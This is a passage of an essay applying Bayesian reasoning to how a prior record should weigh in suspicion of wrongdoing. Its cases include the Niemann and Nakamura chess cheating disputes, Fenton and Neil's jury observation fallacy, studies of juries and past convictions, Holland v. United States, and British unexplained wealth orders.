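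Nakamura replied to Kramnik that it was unfair to pick 46 games out of the more than 3,500 he had played on the site. Maharaj and colleagues reject this reply because it violates the *likelihood principle*, which says that the evidence data provide about competing hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data. The reason for stopping an experiment is therefore irrelevant. If one researcher tosses a coin until she gets bored and another plans to toss it exactly 46 times, the same results provide the same evidence about the coin.

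The principle is sound, but it applies to everything the observer knows, including that an accuser chose these games because they were remarkable. The relevant probability is that of at least one such streak occurring somewhere in the 3,500 games.

Nakamura's 3,500 games make 76 separate blocks of 46. Against opponents like these, an honest Nakamura has about a 3.4% chance of winning at least 45 games in a given block, so the chance that he does it in at least one of the 76 is about 93%. Counting streaks that run across two blocks would raise that figure, and it would be lower if his usual opponents were stronger than these, so it is only a rough guide. But if it is anywhere near right, the streak is almost no evidence of cheating, and Nakamura's reply was the best argument anyone made.

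Maharaj and colleagues would be right if they had compared all 3,500 games with what each hypothesis predicts. Then the choice of starting point wouldn't matter, because the ordinary games and the losses would also count.

The same correction protects the player with a record. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this player cheated somewhere in 3,500 games in a way that was sure to produce such a streak. An honest player also has a 93% chance of producing one in that many games, so finding one raises the probability of cheating only from 5% to 5.4%. The 65% in the table applies only if someone chose the 46 games before knowing the results, for example because they were all the games in one tournament.

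### Hans Niemann

The American chess grandmaster Hans Niemann had both a record of cheating and a win that drew suspicion. On September 4, 2022, aged 19, he beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and implied that Niemann had cheated. Two days after the game, according to Michigan Public's *Hans Niemann is accused of cheating in more than 100 chess games* (2022), Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was 12 and 16. He denied ever cheating in games played in person.

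Chess.com, the largest online chess site, had already removed Niemann from a tournament with a $1 million prize fund. A month later it published a 72-page report, which Doggers summarised in *Chess.com*. The report concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games between July 2015 and August 2020, including several events with prize money, and that he was 17 during some of them. It also called him the fastest-rising top player in the modern history of classical chess, the slow form of the game. Yet Chess.com found no concrete statistical evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game. DW's *Cheating row dominates as US Chess Championship opens* pointed out that Chess.com was buying Carlsen's chess app and so had a commercial reason to side with him. That makes its finding about in-person games more credible.

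#### How suspicious was the rise?

In *Chess cheating*, an October 2022 post on a statistics blog, Price considered Niemann's record of cheating together with his rise. He reasoned that Niemann had either improved faster than any other player in history or cheated, and said he would bet on cheating.

Both halves of that sentence may be true without making cheating likely. Some player has to be the fastest riser in history, and whoever it is will look extraordinary. Bobby Fischer was second on the same list, and he became world champion long before engines could have helped him. We need to know how much more often cheats rise this fast than honest players who study hard, and neither Price nor Chess.com had a figure. One of Price's readers objected that Niemann should be compared only with players who also grew up with strong engines to learn from. Chess.com did compare him with several young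 rivals, and he still came out ahead of most of them, which weakens the objection.

Chess.com also found it notable that Niemann became a grandmaster at 17, later than any of the other 12 players under 25 in the world's top 50. But the late title and the fast rise are largely the same fact, since a player who is behind at 17 and in the top 50 at 19 must have risen fast in between. Counting them as two pieces of evidence would exaggerate the case. Part of the rise may also have been an illusion, because Niemann's rating of 2465 at 17 dates from before the pandemic, and many young players' ratings fell behind their strength during it.

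#### From online to in-person cheating

The record clearly raised the probability that Niemann had cheated in person, but nobody knows by how much. Cheating at home requires only a second screen, while cheating at a top tournament requires getting a device past a metal detector or finding an accomplice. Many people who would cheat at home would never try it at a tournament, and no study seems to have measured how many online cheaters go on to cheat in person.

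David Smerdon, a grandmaster and behavioral economist whom Doggers quotes, put his starting probability of cheating at 10% to 20% and said that some others were above 80%. He thought that Chess.com's report should move everyone towards 50%. This seems to break Bayes' theorem, because the same piece of evidence can't both raise 15% to 50%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 6 in favor of cheating, and lower 80% to 50%, which takes a ratio of 4 against it.

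However, the report found that Niemann had cheated online much more than he admitted, but that Chess.com's review of his in-person games turned up nothing concrete. The first finding gives someone who had believed his account a reason for more suspicion. For someone who already assumed the worst about his online games, only the second finding was new, and it is a reason for less suspicion. Smerdon's advice makes sense if people differed in what they already knew, but there is no reason for them all to end up at the same number.

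These figures are for Niemann ever having cheated in person, so the probability for the Sinquefield Cup alone would be much lower.

#### Regan's findings

FIDE asked Regan to examine Niemann's games at the Sinquefield Cup and in 13 other in-person tournaments over three years. *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*, by TarjeiJS, reports that Regan found no statistical evidence of cheating and that the decision describes Niemann's results as peaks and troughs that fit his expected level of play. In 2022, the chess news site ChessBase had reported that Regan reached a similar verdict on the previous two years of Niemann's games, including those online.

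Regan did find cheating in Niemann's earlier online games. Doggers reported in 2022 that Regan agreed with Chess.com about those games, but Regan's own analysis for FIDE put the number at 32 to 55, compared with Chess.com's figure of more than 100. Some of the games were rated, and some were played after Niemann turned 17, so they contradicted Niemann's account whichever figure is right.

Carlsen objected that the method misses players who cheat on one move per game. By Regan's own rough estimate, the method would have a fair chance of catching a cheat only if he had help on three moves per game over six to nine rounds. If half of those who cheat at this level use that much help, and the method catches half of them, it misses three cheats out of four. A clean result then lowers a 20% probability of cheating only to about 16%.

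Two anonymous grandmasters also reviewed games for FIDE's panel. Neither thought that Niemann had cheated, though one found some of the games "somewhat suspect".

#### FIDE's decision and Niemann's career since

FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, from December 2023, cleared Niemann of cheating in person. Its investigators found no evidence of it at the Sinquefield Cup or in the three years before. But the ethics commission acquitted Carlsen of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation, because Niemann's confession and Chess.com's report gave him reasonable grounds for suspicion. It fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, and said he should have complained to the organizers in confidence.

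The commission called this an "in-between situation", in which a complaint can be well founded even though the accused is not found guilty. We would expect this if the probability of guilt were 10% or 20%, for example. That is hundreds of times higher than for an ordinary player at an ordinary event, but the person is still probably innocent.

Someone estimating a probability needs to distinguish between online and in-person cheating, because evidence of one is only indirect evidence of the other. The commission saw no need to do so, because both attack the integrity of the sport. That may be a fair view of how serious the offences are, but it is less helpful for this purpose.

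Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and Nakamura for $100 million. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, as Morse reports in *Probe says Hans Niemann didn't cheat against Magnus Carlsen in over-the-board match*, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com has let him play on its site again.

In 2022, Smerdon could think of only two things that might resolve the question: a confession or physical evidence, or Niemann continuing to rise towards a rating of 2750 in events with very strict security. No confession or physical evidence has emerged. Niemann has at least stayed among the best players in his country. ChessBase's *US Olympiad teams* (2026) reports that the United States named him in its five-man open team for the 2026 Olympiad, the main team competition in chess. In October he played in the national championship and lost his first game, against Awonder Liang, according to ChessBase's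 *US Championships* (2026).

His four more years at this level make it less likely that his rise depended on cheating, for the same reason that a supervised retest can vindicate a good teacher. If much of his strength had come from an engine, he would have had to keep using it undetected, under far closer scrutiny than before. His later results are much weaker evidence about whether he had help with a move or two in a single game in 2022.

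## Mistakes that a known record invites

In the shop example, a theft conviction raises the probability that stolen money paid for the car from about 4% to about 30%. That is already a large effect, but someone who knows about the conviction can easily give it even more weight without realizing the mistake.

### Counting the record twice

The 30% already includes the effect of the worker's record, because it starts from odds of 1 to 19, the odds for workers with a conviction. Someone who then raises the estimate because the worker has stolen before counts the record twice. This multiplies the odds by about 10.5 a second time, giving 84 to 19, or 82%.

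Hardly anyone would count the same conviction twice in a written calculation, but it happens easily when a case passes from one person to another. Suppose a manager investigates a worker because of a past conviction and asks an auditor to help. The auditor assumes the manager had some other reason for suspicion, then discovers the conviction and treats it as confirmation, although it was the manager's reason in the first place. Similarly, if three colleagues distrust the worker because they have heard about the conviction, their opinions together amount to one piece of evidence.

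You can catch this mistake by asking why the person is being investigated. If the reason is their record, the existence of the inquiry adds no evidence beyond the record itself.

### Fenton and Neil's acquitted defendant

Suppose a jury acquits a man of a serious crime, and newspapers then reveal that he was previously convicted of a similar one. Many people would conclude that the jury probably made a mistake. Fenton and Neil (2000), in *The “Jury Observation Fallacy” and the use of Bayesian Networks*, call this inference the *jury observation fallacy* and argue that the news should usually make us slightly more confident in the acquittal.

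Their model describes what a newspaper reader who knows nothing about the evidence should think. It makes these assumptions:

- One person in a population of 10,000 committed the crime.
- A guilty person has a 10% chance of having a similar previous conviction. An innocent person has a chance of 1 in 10,000.
- There is hard evidence against 95% of guilty people and one in a million innocent people.
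- The police charge almost everyone against whom they have hard evidence. Without it, they charge 1 in 50 people who have a similar conviction and 1 in 100,000 people who don't.
- The jury doesn't know about the conviction. It convicts 99% of the time if there is hard evidence and acquits 99% of the time if there isn't.

A person chosen at random has a 0.01% probability of guilt. Once we learn that the police have charged him and he has stood trial, the probability rises to 88%. Learning that he was acquitted lowers it to 7.4%, and learning that he has a previous conviction lowers it further, to 5.0%.

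The last step is easier to follow with counts. On these assumptions, 1,000 acquitted defendants would divide as follows, with small differences due to rounding.

| | Similar conviction | No similar conviction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 8 | 66 | 74 |
| Innocent | 154 | 772 | 926 |
| Probability of guilt | 5.0% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In the general population, guilty people are 1,000 times as likely as innocent people to have a previous conviction for a similar crime. Among acquitted defendants, the guilty are less likely to have one, at 11% compared with 17% of the innocent. Most of the guilty defendants were charged because of hard evidence and acquitted because the jury made a rare mistake. Many of the innocent defendants were charged because the police had looked for people with similar convictions. This is another case of explaining away, because the previous conviction explains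 why the police would charge an innocent person.

Fenton and Neil found two conditions under which the conviction instead makes guilt more probable. One is that guilty people are at least 2,000 times as likely as innocent people to have a similar conviction. The other is that, when there is no hard evidence, the police charge no more than about 1 in 200 people with such a conviction. Recalculating their model gives thresholds of about 1,500 times and 1 in 84, which are closer to their own assumptions.

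Both conditions follow from comparing two effects of a similar conviction. In this model, it multiplies the odds of guilt by about 1,100 and an innocent person's chance of being charged by 2,000. Roughly speaking, the conviction lowers the probability of guilt after an acquittal only if the second number is larger.

#### Is the model realistic?

The figure of 1 in 50 affects the result most and has the least support. Fenton and Neil imagine that ten people in the population have a similar conviction, and that the police arrest one of them in the 20% of cases that lack hard evidence. But their other assumptions imply that only about one person has such a conviction. Using ten throughout would strengthen the result, lowering the probability of guilt from 3.1% to 0.5%.

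Fenton and Neil cite British figures showing that over 60% of people arrested, 62% of those charged and 67% of those convicted had a previous conviction. But those figures would look much the same if the police had followed good evidence and most offenders had offended before. It is harder to believe that prosecutors would so often take someone to trial because of a record alone.

The 5.0% also depends on a very accurate jury. If juries went against the hard evidence 10% of the time, the probability of guilt would be 46% after the acquittal and 34% after the news of the conviction. The conviction would still count in the man's favor, but nobody could be confident he was innocent.

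The effect is plausible when the record clearly led to the accusation, for example because detectives found the man's name in a database. It is much less plausible when they found him through a witness or a camera.

Similarly, suppose the shop's owner investigates a worker and finds nothing, and a colleague later hears about the worker's conviction. The conviction may be why the owner investigated, so the colleague would be wrong to conclude from it that the owner must have missed something. In the shop example, a conviction multiplies the odds of theft by about 10.5. It would therefore make the cleared worker less likely to be a thief only if it made the owner more than about ten times as likely to investigate an innocent person. If it made the owner only three times as likely to do so, the cleared worker would still be more likely to be a thief than a cleared worker without a record.

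### Watching some people more than others

Suppose 10% of workers steal, whether or not they have a record, but an employer watches those with a record more closely and so catches 60% of the thieves among them, compared with 20% of the other thieves. For every 1,000 workers in each group, the employer will catch 60 thieves with a record and 20 without. In the company's files, a record will seem to triple the risk of theft, although it makes no difference. Official reoffending rates could have the same flaw, an objection that Redmayne tried to answer with DNA evidence.

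Closer watching need not make a particular gain better or worse evidence. Suppose colleagues notice 90% of the visible gains of workers with a record and only 30% of everyone else's. For a worker with a record, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9 × 40%) / (0.9 × 5%) = 8,

the same as before, because the 0.9 cancels out. The ratio changes only if close attention picks up a different mix of gains. Someone who watches a worker closely will also notice new shoes and a weekend away, which honest people can often afford. If this raises the share of thieves with a noticeable gain from 40% to 50%, and the share of honest workers with one from 5% to 10%, the ratio drops to 5 and the probability of theft to 21%.

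Observers may also overlook unexplained gains by people without a record. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers, 50 of them with a theft conviction, and the rates from the shop example apply. About three of the 50 will have an unexplained gain, and one of those three gains will come from theft. About 49 of the other 950 will have an unexplained gain, and two of those gains will come from theft. A manager who notices only the gains of people with a record may catch one thief, miss the other two, and conclude from experience that thieves have records.

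Extra attention can also produce better evidence. In *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths* (2011), the philosopher Larry Laudan and the law professor Ronald Allen suggest that police and prosecutors may work harder on cases against repeat offenders and so bring stronger ones to court, though they have no direct measurement of this. If they are right, a high conviction rate among people with records partly reflects good evidence, but also how little effort went into looking for evidence against everyone else.

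The colleague in the shop can check whether they have been watching everyone in the same way by trying to remember what the other workers have bought this year. If nothing comes to mind, the colleague probably has not.

### When a record ends the search for other explanations

*Asymmetries in prior conviction reasoning* (Cowley and Colyer, 2010) tested whether a record stops people from thinking of innocent explanations. Participants read a few sentences, adapted from a real case, about a man accused of killing his girlfriend's 18-month-old daughter with a blow to the head. Some also read that he had served three years for physically abusing a former girlfriend's child. All chose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "cannot decide", rated his guilt from 0 to 10, and could give reasons.

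In a pilot study with 54 people, the average guilt rating was about 3.4 without a conviction, 5.9 with one and 6.3 with two. Even so, 89% of participants answered "cannot decide", which was sensible given how little they knew.

The next study had 72 people in six groups of 12. Half the groups read about one conviction. Some groups also read that the killer and the accused were both left-handed, or that both were right-handed. The table shows how many people in each group answered "guilty".

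| | Nothing about handedness | Both right-handed | Both left-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conviction mentioned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One conviction | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Cowley and Colyer then counted the reasons people gave for how the man might be innocent, such as that the girl could have fallen. The 36 people who knew of no conviction gave 30 of these reasons. The 36 who knew of one gave only 13, even though they gave more reasons of all kinds, about 130 compared with about 90.

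The difference is large, but the evidence for it is thin. The result depends on how the researchers classified 43 remarks, and a second person checked only 5% of the responses. The statistical test also treated the remarks as independent, although one person could make several. In the pilot study, the third of participants who had read about no conviction also suggested more of the innocent possibilities (60%), but that result was not statistically significant.

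The verdicts are weaker evidence of a mistake. Cowley and Colyer think the conviction led people to overrate the left-handed match. But only about 10% of people are left-handed, so a left-handed match should multiply the odds of guilt by about 10, with or without a conviction. If the conviction had already made the odds high, the match could reasonably lead someone to answer "guilty". The people who made an error were those who gave the left-handed match no more weight than a right-handed one, which is almost worthless as evidence. With 12 people per group, the difference between five guilty verdicts and one could also easily be chance.

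Cowley and Colyer argue that a conviction makes people picture a guilty man and then interpret the other evidence to fit that picture. The experiments don't establish whether this is right. In *Reasoning about Criminal Evidence*, Cowley used the same groups of 54 and 72 people to argue that each conviction makes guilt seem incrementally more probable.

In a third study, 48 people rated a convicted child sex offender who was about to leave prison. Sixteen of them learned that he had another similar conviction, and the share of this group who thought he would reoffend rose from 19% to 81%. Another 16 learned that he had no other similar conviction, and their judgments hardly changed. Cowley and Colyer present this asymmetry as a bias, but some asymmetry is correct if such convictions are uncommon, just as an employer learns very little from a clean background check.

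Forgetting innocent explanations could greatly raise a colleague's estimate of the probability that the shop worker stole. In the example, 475 honest workers and 200 thieves have an unexplained gain. Suppose the conviction shortens the colleague's list of innocent explanations as much as it did in the experiment, from 30 to 13, and the forgotten explanations are as common as the rest. The colleague would then allow for only 206 of the honest workers and put the probability of theft at 49%.

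To avoid this, the colleague can imagine that someone without a record had bought the car, and list the ways that person might have paid for it. The colleague should consider each of those explanations for the worker too, even if some are less likely.

### Accepting weaker proof

Suppose two workers, one with a record of theft and one without, are each 60% likely to have stolen. The owner keeps the worker without a record, because 60% is not enough to dismiss someone, but dismisses the other. The owner has counted the record twice, first as part of the evidence behind the 60% and again to lower the probability required for dismissal.

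Laudan and Allen stress the difference between believing that a record makes guilt more probable, which is a judgment about evidence, and believing that it justifies convicting someone on less proof, which is a judgment about which errors are worse. Laudan has defended a lower standard of proof for repeat offenders as a deliberate policy, but an owner who applies one without noticing has not decided to do so.

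#### Eisenberg and Hans on real juries

The legal scholars Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans looked for this effect in real trials, using a survey of judges, lawyers and jurors in felony cases in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Washington and the Bronx in 2000 and 2001. American courts often let prosecutors reveal a defendant's past convictions if the defendant testifies, but only to help the jury decide whether to believe the testimony.

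Dorf on Law's *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009) summarises findings that a record did not change how credible jurors found the defendant, but made them less reluctant to convict in marginal cases. Eisenberg and Hans inferred that the threshold for conviction seems to be lower for defendants with a record.

It is reasonable to guess that jurors lower their standard of proof when they hear about a past conviction, but verdicts alone can't confirm it. A juror who needs 90% certainty to convict, and whose certainty rises from 85% to 92% on hearing about the conviction, will change their vote without lowering the standard. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would need to ask jurors both how probable they thought guilt was and how probable it had to be for them to convict.

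#### Does it matter if the jury finds out?

Laudan and Allen used the same survey to argue that revealing a record does much less damage than lawyers think. Juries convicted about 76% of defendants with a record and 56% of those without. But they convicted defendants with a record at almost the same rate whether or not they heard about it.

| Defendant | Convicted if the jury learned of a record | Convicted if it did not |
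|---|---|---|
| Had a record and testified | 77.8% | 76.6% |
| Had a record and did not testify | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| Had no record and testified | | 41% |
| Had no record and did not testify | | 70% |

Jurors may usually be able to guess whether a defendant has a record. Defendants with a clean record tend to say so, testify and call character witnesses, so a defendant who does none of these things probably has a record. If so, keeping it secret only leaves jurors to imagine what it contains.

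Mock trials provide some support for this. Laudan and Allen cite a study by Sally Lloyd-Bostock in which about 22% of mock jurors voted to convict when they heard nothing about a record, and about 23% when they heard of a recent, similar conviction. When the conviction was old or for a different kind of crime, fewer than 6% voted to convict. Perhaps the jurors who heard nothing imagined something worse, but each group had only about 35 people. Macleod (2023) also found that mock jurors filled gaps in a biased way when they lacked information about a past conviction that US courts must withhold.

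Bellin (2018), in *The Silence Penalty*, disagrees with Laudan and Allen. He thinks jurors punish defendants both for a known record and for staying silent. Defendants often stay silent to hide a record, so they escape one penalty and suffer the other. This would explain why silent defendants were convicted at about the same rate with a record (72%) as without one (70%).

Bellin tested this on about 400 people, who read about a man accused of breaking into a store and stealing jewelry. In every version, an alibi witness said the two of them had been watching a baseball game together. When the defendant also testified and participants heard of no record, 62% voted to convict. The figure was 76% when he stayed silent, 73% when he testified and they learned of a fraud conviction, and 82% when he testified and they learned of a robbery conviction. Participants were told to use the conviction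 only to judge his credibility. Fraud is more relevant to honesty than robbery is, so the higher figure for robbery suggests that they were considering whether he was the kind of person who steals.

He also rejects Laudan and Allen's claim that earlier mock-jury experiments contradict each other. Of the four studies they cite against the usual view, three were about illegal or inadmissible recordings, not previous convictions. In the fourth, a co-defendant with a reason to lie had mentioned the conviction.

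Bellin's experiment is better evidence of the effect of disclosure than the real trials are, because participants were randomly assigned to learn of a conviction or not. In the real trials, defendants chose whether to testify and judges chose what to admit, so the groups may have differed in other ways. One of the percentages also comes from very few cases. Bellin notes that juries learned of the record in only 12 of 137 trials where a defendant with a record didn't testify.

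But one group in the table doesn't fit his explanation well. Some defendants with a record testified without the jury learning of it, so they should have escaped both penalties. Juries still convicted 76.6% of them, compared with 41% of defendants without a record who testified. Part of that gap could be because the evidence against people with records was stronger, as Laudan and Allen suggest, or because more of them were guilty.

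The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bellin designed his case to be close, and Laudan and Allen reply to such experiments that almost any new evidence can tip a close case. They believe that most real trials aren't close, and point out that only about 7.5% end with a hung jury. Disclosing a record could therefore have little effect on the overall conviction rate and still matter a lot in close cases, and a case about an unexplained car is nearly always close.

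American rule-makers still see danger in disclosing a defendant's past convictions. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) voted 7–2 to recommend a stricter test for using convictions against defendants who testify. A conviction for a crime that doesn't involve dishonesty would be admitted only if its value as evidence about truthfulness substantially outweighed its prejudicial effect. The committee had found that many courts were misapplying the current test and admitting convictions for crimes similar to the one charged.

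An owner can guard against a shifting standard by deciding, before investigating anyone, how probable theft must be to justify a dismissal. If the owner then accepts a lower probability for the worker with the record, they should at least be able to say why.

### Overrating one's eye for a cheat

People who have dealt with cheats often believe they can recognize one. In chess experiments by David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, accusations of cheating were correct 69% of the time, compared with 50% for accusations made at random.

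Accusations in the experiment were right 69% of the time, which shows some skill, but much less than it seems to. If random accusations are right half the time, the starting odds are even, and an accusation raises them to 69 to 31, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2. Outside the experiment, the starting odds are usually much lower.

| Starting probability of cheating | Probability after an equally skilled accusation |
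|---|---|
| 50% (the experiment) | 69% |
| 5% (assumed for a player with a record) | 10% |
| 2% (Regan's higher online rate) | 4% |
| 1% (Regan's lower online rate) | 2% |

An accuser who expects to be right 69% of the time in ordinary online games is ignoring the base rate, a mistake psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. In a classic problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of the cabs in a city are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies the color correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Most people put the probability that the witness is right at or near 80%, but it is actually 41%. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 blue cabs and mistake 17 green ones for blue, so only 12 of the 29 reports of a blue cab would be right. Counting the cabs makes the answer easier to see, but most people still get such problems wrong,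 as Schulz and colleagues found with their students.

A record can lead people to mistakenly rely on a base rate that doesn't fit the person, such as the reoffending rate for all convicted thieves.

A known record also makes mistakes harder to discover. If an accusation against someone with a clean record isn't borne out, the accuser will probably accept that it was wrong. If the person has a record, the accuser can always believe that the person got away with it, much as newspaper readers do in Fenton and Neil's example. After several such cases, the accuser may remember only correct accusations and guilty people who escaped. Writing down every suspicion before anyone knows the outcome would give a more accurate success rate.

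## Asking for an explanation and judging the answer

The worker knows where the $12,000 came from, so the colleague could ask. The answer is evidence, and its weight depends on how much more often honest workers would give it than thieves would. The likelihood ratios for answers in the shop example are assumptions, like its other inputs.

### Showing a loan agreement

Suppose the worker shows the colleague a genuine agreement for a $12,000 car loan. Loans account for 152 of the 475 honest gains, or 32%. If only 3.2% of the thieves with a visible gain could show such an agreement, an honest worker with a visible gain is ten times as likely as a thief with one to have it. The odds of theft were 8 to 19. Dividing them by ten gives 0.8 to 19, which lowers the probability from 30% to about 4%. Some chance of theft remains because a few thieves also take out loans, and may repay them with stolen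 money.

Having no loan agreement is much weaker evidence of theft than having one is evidence against it, because most honest workers didn't pay with a loan. About 194 thieves and 323 honest workers would have no agreement to show, so the probability of theft rises only to 37%.

The worker might also say the money was a loan but show no proof. A thief who needs a cover story will probably pick an ordinary one. If 60% of the thieves would claim a loan, 120 thieves and 152 honest workers would give this answer, and the probability of theft would be 44%. So an ordinary answer can slightly raise the probability of theft. It is still useful because the colleague can now check for a loan agreement. All 152 honest borrowers have one, but only about 6 of the 120 thieves do.

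All this assumes that the colleague can tell a genuine agreement from a fake, which depends partly on the type of record. If the worker's earlier offence had been forging invoices, a thief with that skill might produce a convincing agreement 16% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be only 2 in the worker's favor, and the probability of theft would fall to 17% instead of 4%. Confirmation directly from the lender would bring it most of the way down to 4%. Using the record here doesn't count it twice, because the starting odds don't include how well the worker could fake a document.

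### Refusing to answer

Now suppose the worker tells the colleague to mind their own business. If 40% of thieves and 20% of honest workers would refuse to explain, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds of theft rise to 16 to 19, or about 46%, so a worker who refuses is still slightly more likely to be honest than not.

People who haven't stolen anything have plenty of reasons to refuse to explain a gain. They may find the question insulting or think their finances are private. The money may have come from a partner who is married to someone else, or from a parent who doesn't want the other children to know. Some have done something else wrong, such as not paying tax on cash from weekend work.

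A person with a record may have more of these reasons than most people. They may expect disbelief whatever they say, or have learned from police interviews that it is safer to say nothing. Banks may turn them down, so they borrow from friends who put nothing in writing. They may have a second employer who doesn't know about the conviction. They may also guess, often correctly, that nobody has asked the other workers the same question. If these reasons raise the share of honest workers who refuse to explain from 20% to 35%, a refusal barely changes the probability of theft, which is about 32%.

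The 40% for thieves may be too high as well. Refusing to explain draws attention, while a lie about a gift from an uncle is easy to tell, so a thief who has thought ahead may be more willing to answer than an honest person.

### Holland v. United States

American tax prosecutors have the colleague's problem on a larger scale when they can see that someone has become richer but can't identify the income. They can use the *net worth method*. Investigators work out what a taxpayer owned, minus debts, at the start and end of a year. They add the year's living expenses to the increase and compare the total with the income on the tax return. If the total is much larger, the prosecution claims that the taxpayer hid the difference.

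The leading decision on this method is the US Supreme Court's *Holland v. United States* (1954). By the government's figures, Marion Holland and his wife were worth about $19,000 at the start of 1946. They then bought a hotel with a bar and restaurant. Over three years they reported about $31,000 in taxable income, while their net worth grew by about $113,000. A jury acquitted Holland for 1946 and 1947 but convicted him and his wife of trying to evade tax for 1948.

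The Hollands claimed that they already had $113,000 in cash in 1946, including $104,000 from before 1933. They said they had kept it mostly in $100 bills, at various times in a canvas bag, a suitcase and a metal box. If that was true, most of the apparent gain was money they already had.

The government had no direct evidence against the hoard, so it relied on how the couple had lived. In the 1920s and 1930s they lost their café business and ran up $35,000 in debts that they never paid. They lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20. They lived apart for about eight years to save money, and for part of that time Mrs. Holland worked at a movie theater to support herself and their son. When they started spending, they paid in installments and with small bills.

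People hiding cash from their creditors might well pretend to be poor, so the unpaid debts alone are not strong evidence. But it is hard to believe that a couple with $104,000 in a suitcase would live apart for eight years to save money.

The Court upheld the convictions, but it called the method "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that judges must watch its use closely. An honest taxpayer may be unable to reconstruct his financial history, and jurors may treat a chart of the government's figures as proof of a crime. The US Supreme Court therefore required three things:

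- The government must establish the taxpayer's opening net worth with reasonable certainty, since any asset it misses will later look like income.
- It must investigate leads that the taxpayer supplies, if it can reasonably check them and they would establish innocence. Otherwise the judge may treat them as true and find the case too weak to put to a jury.
- It must offer evidence that the increase came from taxable income. Evidence of a likely source is enough.

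The agents had not checked two of the Hollands' claims, that some of the cash came from selling two cafés in the 1920s and that some came from exchanging $12,000 in gold at a named bank in 1933. The Court excused the agents because both claims could be true even if the couple no longer had the money in 1946. That seems right, since a lead is worth following only if the result could change the answer.

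The government pointed to the hotel as the likely source. Business had apparently grown, but the hotel's reported profits in 1948 were about a quarter of what the previous owner had declared for a comparable period. The Hollands had also destroyed the cash register tapes, and their books did not include more than $12,500 of takings that they had spent on restaurant supplies that year.

The Court thought it unreasonable to make the government also rule out every gift, loan and inheritance, calling each possibility "as unlikely as it is difficult to disprove". This argument would be weak without the evidence about the hotel, because explanations that are each unlikely can together be more likely than guilt, as in the shop example.

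In *United States v. Massei* (1958), the US Supreme Court corrected an appeals court that had said the government must always prove a likely source of the income. The government doesn't need to show where the income came from if it rules out every possible nontaxable source.

For the shop worker, the equivalent steps are showing a likely source of stolen money, such as shortages that follow the worker's shifts, or ruling out the honest sources. Ruling out the honest sources is harder to complete, since eliminating the five listed explanations for the car raised the probability of theft only to 72%.

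Under *Holland*, the burden of proof stays with the government, but once the government has established its case, the defendant "remains quiet at his peril". Requiring evidence first also makes sense as a matter of probability, because an honest person may ignore a vague suspicion but has a much stronger reason to speak when the evidence is serious and a bank statement would answer it.

### Unexplained wealth orders

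Britain has gone further. Since 2018, an enforcement agency has been able to ask the High Court for an *unexplained wealth order*, which requires someone to explain how they came to own particular property. The Home Office's *Unexplained wealth orders annual report 2024 to 2025* lists the conditions. There must be reasonable grounds to suspect that the person holds property worth at least £50,000 in total, and that either their known lawful income could not have paid for it or it came from unlawful conduct. The person must also be a politically exposed person (roughly, a senior foreign official or a close relative of one), or be reasonably suspected of being involved in serious crime or connected with someone who is.

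None of this requires a conviction, though a record would make the suspicion easier to establish. The shop worker's car is far too cheap to qualify.

If an owner fails to respond to an unexplained wealth order without a reasonable excuse, the court in later civil proceedings presumes that the state may take the property. This shifts the burden of proof less than people often suppose. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Unexplained Wealth Order and Interim Freezing Order obtained by CPS* describes the owners of a group of London flats as having three months to "prove" that they bought them with lawful money, but the presumption comes from failing to respond. An owner who does respond can't lose the property until the agency wins a civil case. The agency generally can't use the answers in a criminal prosecution, but a false answer can lead to prison.

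#### Few orders, larger sums

The government expected to use the orders in about 20 investigations a year. *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025), by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, found only eight such investigations in the first seven years. Four had succeeded, recovering an estimated £43.1 million, or 2.3% of all criminal assets British agencies recovered in that time.

Counts differ because one investigation can involve several orders. The Home Office reports that agencies applied for five orders in the year to May 2025 and obtained all five. *Unexplained Wealth Orders* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's answer to Parliament, says that two of these had led to recoveries by April 2026. One recovery was a property that sold for £1.1 million, and the other was a settlement worth about £20 million. Both are included in the £43.1 million.

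The sums have since grown. In November 2026, two Chinese nationals agreed to hand over £55 million of assets linked to a money-laundering scandal in Singapore (Taylor, 2026, *Quick wins, lost scrutiny*), more than the four earlier successes combined. Other recent orders cover the London flats, worth over £81 million, and £29.1 million in two bank accounts (Solicitors Journal, *NCA v Chameleon Capital Holdings*). In October 2026, the High Court froze about £50 million of property belonging to two British citizens, including a yacht and eight cars. Neither has a conviction, according to Colliander (2026, *Lyxyacht och åtta bilar frysta*).

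These figures don't show how often the suspicion was correct, because most of the money came from settlements. Spotlight on Corruption complains that wealthy suspects often keep a large part of their assets, admit nothing and avoid a public hearing of the evidence. The £20 million settlement was with Binghai Su, whom Singapore never charged. ArtDependence's *Dinosaur Bones forfeited to settle unexplained Wealth Order Case* reports that he asked the court to discharge the order instead of responding to it. He settled on the day of the hearing and gave up assets including three dinosaur skeletons. An honest owner with good documents would seldom surrender £20 million, so a settlement on that scale is evidence of guilt. It would be much weaker evidence if the owner kept most of the property and settling mainly saved legal fees.

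#### National Crime Agency v Baker

The best-known failure concerned three London homes whose beneficial owners were Dariga Nazarbayeva, a Kazakh politician, and her son Nurali Aliyev. The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, suspected that Aliyev's dead father had embezzled the money that paid for the homes. In April 2020 the High Court discharged all three orders, ruling that the agency's assumption about the father was unreliable, the Law Gazette reported.

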